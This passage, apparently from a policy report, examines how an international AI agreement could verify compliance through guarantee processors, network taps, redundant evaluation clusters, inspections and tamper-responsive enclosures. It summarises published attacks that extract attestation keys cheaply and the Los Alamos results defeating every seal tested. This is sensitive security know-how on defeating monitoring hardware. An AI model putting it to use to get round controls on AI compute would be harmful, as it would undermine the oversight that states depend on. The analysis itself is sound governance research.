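Intel and AMD did not treat these results as product failures because they consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's notice on the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), says the findings do not change the company's "previous out of scope statement for these types of physical attacks". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". SecurityWeek reports that both companies took this position on all three attacks.

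Nertney and Mandakolathur say Nvidia's protection should withstand "basic physical attacks", including devices that spy on the connections to a computer's memory, but list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. But Nvidia's protection also depends on an Intel or AMD processor with TDX or SEV-SNP, and Intel and AMD treat attacks with such devices as out of scope. Chuang and colleagues got past Nvidia's check by breaking the Intel part of the system. A guarantee processor that relied on commercial components would inherit their exclusions.

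Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers can answer that they designed these products for data centres whose operators keep intruders out. That is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud provider, but under a treaty the operator is the party suspected of cheating.

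### How far the evidence carries

The 2025 attacks show that a state could cheaply defeat a treaty that relied on attestations from current commercial processors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of possible treaty mechanisms similarly says that current security measures on AI chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key and using it to fake the chip's location.

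We can't infer from these attacks what it would cost to defeat a purpose-built guarantee processor. Server processors have to protect huge amounts of memory outside the chip. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel weakened its memory encryption when it raised the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A guarantee processor needs much less memory, so it could keep its keys on the chip and use stronger encryption for everything else. It would also sit inside a secure enclosure, which the servers in these experiments did not have.

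For a device of that kind, the third premise rests mostly on expert judgement. Petrie and Aarne think that states can likely compromise the best current enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate the cost per additional device. Their view supports the claim that a state can break the assumptions, but leaves open whether it could afford to do so on a useful scale. The fall from $170,000 to under $1,000 at least gives reason to distrust high cost estimates that nobody has tried to beat.

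### Proofs that allow for faults

One reply is that a proof need not assume perfect hardware. Kunz and Stoffel, in *Microarchitectures as Root-of-Trust in Computing Systems*, want proofs about chips to start from an explicit threat model of what needs protection and what the attacker can do. In one of their examples, the attacker can use a laser to cause faults anywhere on the chip.

To prove something about such an attacker, engineers first define a set F of possible faults. F might contain every change to a single bit at a single moment. If C is the circuit and C_f is the same circuit with fault f, they then try to prove that

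for every input x and every fault f in F, C_f(x) = C(x) or C_f raises an alarm.

The circuit then either gives the right answer or detects an error. Researchers have built several tools for this kind of work, including *FIVER*, which checks countermeasures against faults, and *µArchiFI*, which models faults inside a processor. *Optimal Circuit Synthesis of Linear Codes for Error Detection and Correction* (2026) cites both. Other work, such as *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025), analyses the software that runs on a faulty processor.

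A proof that a design tolerates faults covers only the faults it assumes can occur. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting an answer if two agree. Engineers could prove that a fault in any one processor does not change the accepted answer. The proof would not cover an attacker who causes the same error in two of them, or who interferes with the circuit that counts the votes.

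Adding more faults to F makes the problem grow quickly. Suppose a fault can strike at 100,000 places in a circuit, during any of 1,000 clock cycles. That gives 100 million possible single faults and about 5 quadrillion pairs. Verification tools don't have to try each pair separately, but this growth helps explain why it is tempting to consider only one fault at a time.

Tests have the same limitation. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026) describes an encryption program for small processors. In early tests, a single fault could bypass its authentication. After the researchers added redundant checks, the program failed safely in more than 2,600 trials. They limit their conclusion to the "single-point logical model" they tested, so the result doesn't cover several faults at once.

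Fault models also don't cover leaks. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on an AMD server. The code they attacked takes the same time whatever the key is, so nobody can infer the key from its timing, but the researchers got it through a different channel. Engineers can include leaks in a threat model too, but only through channels they have already thought of.

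This reply weakens the premise that every proof assumes well-behaved hardware, which is enough to correct the conclusion that further proof eventually adds nothing. A proof can allow for some hardware faults, although it still assumes that the attacker's faults belong to F. Causing two precise faults at the same moment is harder than causing one, so a proof about faults can make the physical attack itself harder, while further proof of the ordinary kind, about code on perfect hardware, can't.

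### One key for each chip

Another reply is that services can limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key. Chuang and colleagues could use one stolen key to make false claims about any computer, because the services they tested accepted attestations without establishing which machine produced them. Some services have since started to check where the hardware is. A stricter remedy is to accept attestations only from specific processors known to be in secure places.

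A treaty could do something similar with its table of public keys. If every guarantee processor has its own key, and the table links each key to one chip in one data centre, a state that steals a key can falsify only that chip's records. It would need 10,000 keys to falsify the records of 10,000 chips.

This works only if the rest of the design doesn't undo it. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all shared one master key. They got the key by breaking into a single machine, and it exposed the whole network's confidential data.

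Some of Petrie and Aarne's suggestions have a similar weakness. In their scheme for encrypted clusters, each device uses one session key for everything it sends. Anyone who breaks into a receiving device can use that key to read the sender's messages or forge new ones. Petrie and Aarne propose that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with their private keys, which would make forgeries easier to detect.

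Their certificate for a training run is a more serious case, because a single guarantee processor signs for the whole cluster. One stolen key could certify a false total for thousands of chips. The treaty could require every chip to sign its own entry in the log. With ordinary 64-byte signatures, this would add about 64 megabytes to a certificate covering a million chips, which seems a small burden.

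Revocation means removing a stolen key from the table so that nobody accepts it. The other governments first have to find out about the theft. False certificates look the same as honest ones, and the owner can keep the real device from signing anything that contradicts them, so the governments would have to learn of the theft from an inspection, an informant or an intelligence service. Even then, revocation can't recover model weights that somebody has already copied or restore limits that a chip's owner has already removed.

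Separate keys don't affect the first two premises, since the state can still break into a device and practise beforehand. They weaken the third premise, because each successful attack gains the state less. Revocation weakens it further only if somebody is likely to discover the theft.

### Costs that grow with the number of chips

Petrie and Aarne say that whether a state could repeat a physical attack across a whole data centre depends on how often the modification succeeds, whether enough equipment is available, and how much time and money each device takes. A state might be willing to spend $10 million to defeat one device and still be unable to defeat 100,000. This also weakens the premise that a state can break the assumptions at a price it is willing to pay.

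But the number of devices gives little protection if each is easy to attack. At 15 minutes per machine, the time reported for *TEE.fail*, 100 technicians could get through 100,000 machines in about six weeks, and they could reuse their equipment. Practice also improves the success rate and shortens the work on each device. The reply therefore depends on an enclosure that keeps each attack difficult even after the state has learned how to carry it out.

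### The cheapest remaining route

The claim that physical attack sets the limit is about the easiest way to cheat that remains after formal verification has removed some of the others. The limit has no single value, because the easiest way to cheat depends on what the state wants.

To steal a model's weights, a state may have to open only one device. In that case, formal verification helps only until a software attack is as hard as opening that device. That limit is low, so proof arguably removes mainly the easy software attacks.

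To remove the controls from a whole fleet, the state has to physically open thousands of devices or find one software flaw that works on all of them. Even a flaw that is very expensive to find can cost less than opening the devices. Formal verification therefore keeps adding assurance for a fleet long past the point where it would stop helping to protect a single secret. Falsifying a training record can resemble stealing a single secret if the treaty accepts one device's signature for the whole cluster, and attacking a fleet if it doesn't.

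A stronger enclosure also justifies spending more on formal verification. Suppose a state wants one secret from a device and could find a suitable firmware flaw for $1 million. Removing the flaw makes no difference if the state can open the device for $1,000, but it raises the cost of the secret tenfold if opening the device costs $10 million.

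## The case for inspection and redundancy in place of a trusted chip

In a working draft, Cankaya proposes doing without a single processor that both sides have to trust. Each state would rely only on computers it made itself. The few components that both must trust would contain no computing logic, so either side could examine them fairly easily. Guards, cameras and random inspections would provide much of the protection that flexHEG gets from its secure enclosure.

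One reason is that new AI hardware takes years to arrive, while Cankaya wants equipment that states could fit to existing data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1 percent of what the AI hardware costs. The other reason comes from nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust. According to Cankaya, they failed with anything more complex than a very minimal custom chip.

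### Records first, questions later

Suppose a host state runs a data centre and a rival wants to check what the AI chips there are doing. Cankaya's system would work roughly like this:

1. The rival installs network taps, which copy passing traffic, on the links that connect each group of AI chips to the outside world. A group might contain a few hundred chips.
2. Each tap turns the traffic into hashes and sends only the hashes to the rival. They reveal nothing about the data, but the host can't later substitute different data without changing them.
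3. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends out. The host recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap is leaking nothing else.
4. The host keeps the original data on its own premises, along with a list of the jobs it belongs to.
5. Later, the rival picks some hashes at random. The host has to feed the matching data into a small, isolated computing facility inside the data centre.
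6. At least three clusters in this facility check the data against the hashes, rerun the AI computation and look for breaches of the agreement. The host trusts one cluster, the rival trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
7. If the clusters agree, the result goes to both states. Normally it contains little more than the list of hashes that passed.

The taps record everything before anyone knows which records the rival will choose, so the host can't alter or remove only those records. The rival can also recheck old records with better software for as long as the host has to keep them.

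These records would help enforce more kinds of rules than flexHEG's count of operations. Cankaya doubts that a count of training operations reveals enough, because a state could use a permitted model for something the agreement forbids, such as a covert influence campaign. Rerunning a sample of the requests sent to the model could expose such use.

The reruns have to match the original exactly, which is difficult because AI chips round numbers at each step, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Cankaya proposes that the host log the details that affect rounding, such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the results of one small language model this way, using software not yet optimized for speed.

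Training is harder to record than everyday use. The chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data among themselves, so either the monitored group has to include the whole cluster or the taps have to sample much faster connections. Nobody has yet shown that cheap optical taps can sample at those speeds.

### Why duplicates help

If the host switched off a tap, the rival would notice that the hashes were missing. To cheat undetected, the host would have to make the tap produce false hashes that survived a later challenge. In the evaluation facility, it would also have to make the rival's cluster, and perhaps the third party's, agree with its own.

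This protection depends on the clusters failing in different ways. If all three used the same software library, one flaw in it could compromise them all. Cankaya therefore wants separate suppliers and little shared code, which makes the facility more expensive to build and maintain.

The host needs protection too, because the rival's cluster will handle the host's model weights and customer data. Before any message leaves, the host's equipment receives and retransmits the light signal, which removes anything hidden in its timing or wavelength. The rival gets a copy of the new signal to confirm that the host hasn't changed the content. A deliberate malfunction could still leak one bit, so the two states would agree in advance how many malfunctions to tolerate.

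The parts that both states must trust are the fibre splitters, the one-way links and the physical barriers around the equipment. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope. Cankaya suggests making these parts easy to swap, so that inspectors can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

### Guards in place of a tamper-proof box

Cankaya judges that full assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary is "unlikely to be solved in the near future (if ever)". Seals and similar devices remain useful as an extra layer, but people or cameras would have to watch the equipment for as long as it is in use, recording who enters the data centre and which devices each person touches. Sensors would monitor for suspicious radio or sound signals, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the optical parts.

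The host can still practise attacks on copies in its own laboratory, but it can't secretly move a monitored machine to a lab bench for a week. Even an attack that takes 15 minutes on an unguarded server is much harder to carry out while a rival is watching by camera.

The guards also have to make sure that no data gets around the taps, for instance by radio or through the power cables. Cankaya thinks keeping such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second is far more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the same channel could carry nearly two million words of plain text a day. The limit is therefore very effective against stealing or exporting a model, but much less effective against secretly using one to write reports or code.

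Much of this is still a plan. Nobody has built the hard-wired device that would remove hidden signals from the network traffic, and Cankaya calls the section on threats under-developed. The draft also leaves open how to secure the equipment during installation, when a hostile host would have its best chance to interfere.

### What is left for formal verification

Cankaya still wants formal verification in one place, the clusters that rerun AI jobs. These clusters need fast, complicated chips that nobody can fully secure, so each state would put its own small processor in charge of them. The small processor sends the fast chip the inputs to a job but not the answer that the host claimed, so a compromised chip can't simply return that answer. The small processor then compares the chip's result with the host's answer.

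Its tasks are simple: comparing bits, managing memory, reading file headers and checking signatures. Cankaya holds that only formally verified logic can resist every kind of software attack, and that only very small designs are suitable. TrustGuard, a research prototype that checks a processor's work before releasing the output, is encouraging because its checking unit took just 3,543 lines of hardware code.

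Proof is still valuable in Cankaya's system, but the agreement depends on it less than it would with flexHEG. Under flexHEG, a state needs proof to trust a processor that its rival holds and may have helped design. Cankaya's system mostly requires a state to trust equipment it built itself, and a mistake in one cluster should show up as a disagreement with the others.

### Six layers of checking

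*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar position on redundancy but still gives chips a role in verification. Drawing on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, it identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | How it would expose cheating | Main difficulty |
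|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Untrusted suppliers, and flaws that nobody can repair |
| Network taps | Traffic doesn't match the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware close to the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power use is too high for the declared job | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report a violation | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
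| Interviews | Staff contradict one another | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts or hacking reveal a violation | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues are most sceptical about security features inside the AI chip. The checking state may not trust the company that designed the chip or the factory that made it, and the host controls the building where the chip runs. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to put speed ahead of security. Fixing a serious hardware flaw might require replacing every chip. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

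Baker and colleagues class flexHEG with the network taps, so these criticisms apply less to a separate guarantee processor, whose makers can choose their suppliers and keep the design simple. But Baker and colleagues note that dedicated security devices also have a poor record, and they expect both kinds of technical layer to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. They list formal verification among the more ambitious ways to find flaws, best suited to narrow designs.

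Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also prefer separate devices to new features in AI chips, partly because nobody can check the whole structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it. They estimate that engineers could design and deploy the separate devices in as little as several months, whereas new chip features would take several years to spread.

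Their main proposal is a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. The host's machines would produce hashes of their work, and the host would later reveal the underlying data to the neutral site, where software would test it against the rules. Neither state could see the other's secrets. Cankaya prefers to keep the evaluation inside the host's own facility, so that confidential data doesn't have to leave, even in encrypted form. That requires more evaluation sites, all of which need guards.

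Harack and colleagues describe two sources for the hashes. One is special networking equipment, much like Cankaya's taps, and the other is confidential computing, the family of chip features that includes Intel's TDX and the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Confidential computing is available now, but researchers defeated it in 2025 with equipment costing under $1,000. Harack and colleagues assume that inspectors have examined all the hardware and that somebody monitors it continuously. Without the monitoring, the version that uses confidential computing would have little value against a state.

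The six layers may not be independent. Whistleblowing, interviews and foreign intelligence all depend on people, and one effective security service could frustrate all three. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation, and all six were independent, a cheater would escape them all less than 2 percent of the time. A shared weakness would raise that figure. A state can also choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues point out that a system is only about as strong as its weakest part, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres does little good if hidden ones are easy to run.

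### People who might talk

A large AI project involves many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Defeating the monitoring equipment would require still more people, including specialists in hardware attacks. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, and another thought Europe had at least 200. An inspecting state could plausibly identify most of the leading researchers and give them a chance to talk.

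Under a formal whistleblower programme, employees would have regular private meetings with inspectors and could see what their employer had claimed about their work. The programme might offer rewards, but only for reports that somebody could confirm independently, since money would also attract false accusations.

It is hard to say how well this would work in a country that punishes disclosure severely. The government could limit the secret to a small, closely watched group, and AI systems may reduce the number of engineers it needs. Harack and colleagues think personnel-based methods are too unreliable for an agreement to rely on them alone, but they like that states could introduce these methods quickly.

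Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the host country's permission. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Smaller countries might have to rely on the great powers to watch each other. They would then have to decide how far to believe an accusation from a government that won't reveal its sources.

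### How much a random sample can reveal

Inspectors can't open every device, so it matters how much they learn from a few. Let f be the share of chips that the state has altered and d the chance that an inspection of an altered chip notices the change. If inspectors pick a chip at random, the chance that they pick an altered one and notice is f × d. The chance that they find nothing is 1 − fd. If they inspect n chips, and each inspection is independent of the others, the chance that they find nothing at all is (1 − fd)ⁿ. So

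chance of detection = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

Cankaya gives the version for perfect inspections, where d is 1. The table shows how 300 inspections perform when d is below 1.

| Share of chips altered | Every inspection of an altered chip succeeds | Each has a separate 50% chance | 50% chance that the method works at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 48% |
| 10% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% |

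As long as the sample is a small part of the fleet, the number of inspections needed barely depends on the fleet's size, so 300 inspections work about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. That makes inspection affordable, but 1 percent of a million chips is 10,000, enough for a serious AI project. Inspectors would need about 6,000 inspections to have a 95 percent chance of catching a state that had altered only 0.1 percent of its chips, with d at 50 percent.

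The last column of the table is the most worrying. The formula assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of detecting an alteration. That is reasonable when inspectors miss one because of bad light or haste, since they might spot the next. But if a state can open enclosures without leaving a trace the inspectors know how to find, they will miss every altered chip, however many they examine. If there is an even chance that the state has such a technique, the chance of detection cannot exceed 50 percent. Using several different methods of inspection would then help more than using one method more often.

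Sampling also works badly against small violations. If a state opens one device out of 100,000 to steal a model's weights, 300 random inspections have only a 0.15 percent chance of finding it, assuming an inspection detects tampering on an opened device half the time. Inspections find nothing if the state uses a firmware flaw that leaves no physical mark, so a proof about the code complements them.

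The same arithmetic applies to records of AI jobs, which are much easier to sample than chips. Cankaya considers replacing the evaluation clusters with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private data. (Each proof covers one run of a program, while formal verification covers every run.) Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 processors that answers 17 billion requests a day. With 100 processors reserved for proofs, the host could check about 11,000 of those requests, or one in 1.6 million. If all of them passed, the rival could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the day's requests had broken the rules.

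That is an impressive result for so little work, but 0.028 percent of 17 billion requests could still include nearly 5 million forbidden ones a day. The estimate also relies on the computation measured for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Cankaya expects each proof for a model 100 times larger to need about ten times as much computation.

### When cheating stops being worthwhile

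Inspection doesn't have to catch every violation to prevent one. A covert adversary should be deterred if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If the chance of detection is 78 percent, the penalty for being caught has to be about 1.3 times the gain to deter a violation. At 14 percent, it has to be more than seven times the gain. The chance of detecting the single stolen set of weights is 0.15 percent, so the penalty would have to be more than 600 times the gain, and it's difficult to imagine a credible penalty of that size.

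Repeated inspections improve these odds. If inspectors examined 300 randomly chosen chips every month, the chance of detection would rise from 14 percent for one inspection to about 83 percent over a year, provided that the altered chips stayed in place and the inspection method worked. But a state might need only three months to finish training a forbidden model, so the relevant figure is the chance of detection within that time.

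The penalty for being caught is the hardest part to estimate. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the loss of shared AI benefits, an end to the other side's restraint and, at the extreme, cyber or military attacks. Most of these also hurt the country that imposes them. A country that expects its rivals only to complain won't be deterred, even if it is certain to be caught.

### Refusals and false alarms

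A host with something to hide may refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal itself as a violation, as nuclear agreements effectively do, so that inspectors don't need to prove what was inside.

The case of North Korea shows the strength and the limits of this approach. In 1992 the IAEA found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match the agency's own measurements. In 1993, drawing on American satellite images, the agency asked to inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it suspended its withdrawal a few months later. Inspection had shown other governments that something was wrong, but they still had to decide how to respond, and they never got the full account that access might have provided.

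The host may also have an honest reason to refuse. A data centre might process military plans or medical records, and the inspectors could be spies. In nuclear arms control, host representatives accompany inspectors throughout a visit. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive sites, which would give a host fewer excuses.

Ambiguous results are likely to be more common than refusals. As Cankaya observes, a hash mismatch doesn't show what caused it. The cause could be cheating, a memory error from a cosmic ray or a bug in the evaluation software. If one check in 1,000 failed for innocent reasons, a programme of 3,000 checks a day would produce about three false alarms daily, and a careful cheater's failed checks could be mistaken for them.

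This weakens deterrence, because cheaters respond to the chance of being punished. Suppose inspectors have a 78 percent chance of noticing a violation, but other governments treat only a quarter of such findings as proof. The chance of punishment falls to about 20 percent, so the penalty has to be about five times the gain to deter cheating. Treating every anomaly as a violation would be no better, because Cankaya warns that the agreement would soon collapse, and recalls the confident but mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

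Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly forceful responses. The inspecting state would first ask for an explanation, then sample the suspicious facility more heavily, then request more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, it could demand that the host switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. It might also impose partial penalties for repeated ambiguous incidents, to discourage a state from committing many small violations that add up to a large one.

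Similarly, when a finding is unclear, the IAEA usually remeasures the facility's whole stock of nuclear material. This is slow, and the expense gives operators a reason to keep good records. AI inspectors could recount chips or rerun more jobs, but Cankaya's draft leaves the details of an investigation for later. This is a serious omission, because a system that relies on catching cheaters needs an agreed way to decide who has cheated.

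### Sites that nobody has declared

Network taps can monitor only the data centres that inspectors know about. The IAEA faces the same problem, so it checks that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. At declared sites, its inspectors can examine records, material and tamper-evident cameras. They also visit facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues think similar visits could prevent a host from hiding a second cluster inside a known data centre.

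Finding an entirely secret site is harder. Satellites might spot the building or its power supply, but a state could put it underground or disguise it as something else. Inspectors could follow a random sample of chips from manufacture to disposal, so that a large number couldn't disappear unnoticed. Chips sold before the agreement would be a problem, since somebody would have to trace them afterwards.

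A trusted chip would have an advantage over a network tap if a state moved its AI chips to a secret site. The tap would stay behind, but a guarantee processor would move with the chip and, if it blocks forbidden jobs, would keep blocking them until somebody defeated it. Baker and colleagues therefore list locked, tamper-proof chips as one technical answer to hidden clusters, although they think making such chips is a major challenge.

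The United States may soon require some tracking of exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to make rules for tracking the location of exported AI chips or keeping count of them (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, according to Faisal, but the act was not law as of December 4.

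The draft would allow chips to be tracked through facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips themselves, according to MIT Technology Review reporting summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has since announced that it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for American government audits.

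These options offer very different protection against a state. A company's attestation is worth little if its government has ordered the company to lie. A location signal is harder to fake, but a state that extracts the chip's private key could fake one. An inspector who visits the building and counts the chips doesn't have to rely on the company's word or the key. The act is aimed mainly at smuggling, and none of these methods would show what a chip was computing, but the act could still help a future treaty by establishing where many of the chips are.

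### When a state walks out

Cankaya's system is designed for a host that wants to avoid being caught. An overt adversary can tell the inspectors to leave, disconnect the taps and use every chip in the building as it likes. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

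Inspection would at least make the break obvious, and other states could respond at once. How much that helps depends on how quickly the chips become dangerous. If a forbidden training run takes six months, rivals have time to negotiate, impose sanctions or resume their own projects. If the host already has a dangerous model and only needs to start running it, the warning may help very little.

A guarantee processor that blocks forbidden jobs could delay a host that tried to run them, if the processor's enclosure held, because the host would have to defeat the lock on each chip. States may be reluctant to accept such a lock because whoever controls it might use it against them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of the lock.

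The parties could also keep some of the necessary hardware out of the host's reach. Harack and colleagues note that the location of important equipment, such as a licensing system, affects what each state expects to happen if one leaves the agreement. AI chips that needed regular permission from a neutral country would stop working for a state that left. But a mechanism in each chip would have to enforce that requirement, and the host would be free to attack it.

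## How well protective enclosures hold against a state

A lock inside an AI chip restrains a state that has left a treaty only if the state can't reach the lock. That depends on the secure enclosure, which can record an intrusion, react to it, or be built so that cutting it directly destroys the device's secret key.

### How the enclosures work

A tamper-evident enclosure only leaves evidence of tampering for an inspector, who has to know what an undisturbed enclosure looks like. The usual tools are seals, such as a loop of wire or optical fibre through the lid, and cameras that run day and night. Petrie and Aarne expect this kind of enclosure to be the quickest to develop, because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism and most data centres already have the cameras.

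A tamper-responsive enclosure destroys the secret data inside it when it detects an intrusion. A fine conductor winds back and forth through the walls, and a circuit constantly measures its capacitance or resistance, which changes if somebody makes a hole. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, abnormal voltages and rapid changes in temperature. One experimental design fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures how they reflect inside it, but by April 2025 its developers had tried it only against metal probes. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading out the sensors and letting each one trigger the response by itself, so that an attacker can't disable them all at a single point.

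Erasing keys and data is enough to protect a secret, but restricting future use means ruining the AI chip, and Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do that. With existing chip designs, large capacitors could send a destructive voltage through vital parts of the chip. A new chip could instead include thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny switches that a high voltage permanently closes, and work only while the right ones are open. A more experimental option is to put nanothermite on the chip's surface and ignite it with a small electrical pulse.

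The sensors need a battery to keep working when somebody unplugs the device, and they may have only milliseconds to react. If the device disables the chip when the battery runs flat, an honest owner could lose a working chip stored in a warehouse. But if the device ignores a flat battery, it is left unprotected.

The other approach is to derive the key from the enclosure. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, measures tiny manufacturing irregularities that nobody can reproduce and turns them into a secret number. Engineers usually measure memory cells, but they could instead measure a conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls. The device would then derive its key from the mesh whenever it needed to sign or decrypt something. Cutting the mesh would change the measurements and destroy the key, even if the device had no battery.

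Petrie and Aarne point out some limits of this approach. Working out the key can take seconds, which is too slow for some attacks unless active sensors are also running. The key is also briefly present in the circuit each time the device uses it, so the walls must keep instruments away from that part of the chip. Losing the key doesn't by itself stop the AI chip from running. The manufacturer could encrypt something the chip needs, such as its firmware, but a state that obtained one readable copy could restart all its chips, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy.

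| Enclosure | What it needs | Prove past conduct | Restrict future use | Keep weights secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | Skilled inspectors with regular access | Suitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable, because the inspector arrives after the theft |
| Tamper-responsive | A battery, fast sensors and very few false alarms | Suitable | Suitable if it ruins the chip | Suitable if it erases the keys in time |
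| PUF in the walls | Stable measurements for years, and active sensors against fast attacks | Suitable | Weak, because one leaked copy of the firmware is enough | Partly suitable |

### What happened to 244 seals

The best evidence on tamper-evident devices is old and unfavorable. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years trying to defeat seals, which meant taking a seal off and putting it back, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without anyone detecting the change. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team closely studied 244 designs and defeated every one. Half of the designs had critical, high-security uses, and 46 were in use somewhere in the world to safeguard nuclear material.

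| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies for the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further attack on the same design | 62 cents | 5 cents |

Becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack, but the team never needed sophisticated technology, although the laboratory had plenty.

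Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. On average, an extra dollar spent on a seal delayed the attacker by another 0.3 seconds. Electronic seals had more parts to attack, and inspectors tended to trust the electronic reader even when the seal itself was visibly damaged. In another test, a student tampered with some food and drug packages, and 72 specialists at a conference on seals did no better than chance at picking them out.

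Johnston reports that about 60 percent of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, and another 30 percent had more complicated ones. Many of these countermeasures were changes in procedure, such as giving inspectors a genuine seal for comparison. He thinks a modest seal used carefully can work better than a sophisticated one used badly.

But his team knew what the inspectors should look for, because it had invented the attacks. Treaty inspectors would face methods that a state's laboratory had developed in secret, and a larger random sample doesn't help in that case.

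Johnston found that the main weakness was in storing the alarm. A seal may register an intrusion, but the evidence has to survive until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to repair, hide or replace it. Researchers at Sandia, another American nuclear weapons laboratory, have tried to make the evidence harder to overlook. *Sandia National Laboratories 3D Printing Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* describes their work on materials that visibly "bleed" when penetrated.

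Johnston's own solution is a seal that holds a secret, which he calls anti-evidence, and erases it on detecting an intrusion. An inspector later checks that the secret is still there. The intruder has nothing to repair and can't pass off a counterfeit seal without knowing the secret. The chance of guessing a four-byte secret is about 1 in 4.3 billion.

A guarantee processor's signing key can do the same job. If the enclosure destroys the key during an intrusion, the device can no longer sign certificates, and a foreign government can notice this remotely. The Los Alamos results are therefore a serious warning about adhesive labels and wire loops on server cabinets, but they don't apply directly to enclosures that erase a key, because an attacker has to reach the key before the enclosure erases it.

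### The highest government rating

The main public standard for enclosures that protect keys is FIPS 140, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, an article by the security hardware manufacturer Utimaco, Level 4 is the only one of the standard's four levels meant for places where nobody can guarantee physical security. A Level 4 device has to detect an intrusion as it happens and erase its sensitive data. The first product to reach that level, under the original version of the standard, was the IBM 4758, the device whose keys were later extracted through its software. Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that the device erased its secrets when it detected penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or extreme heat or cold.

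In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. NIST's rules have since moved all certificates under FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, to a historical list after September 21, 2026. NIST's *Certificate #4558*, which gives one version of the IBM 4770 an overall Level 4, listed that date as its expiry. sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* gives the same date for the 4770's predecessor. Federal agencies should not buy a product on the historical list, but they can decide whether to keep using one, according to IBM's *FIPS 140-3 evaluation technology*.

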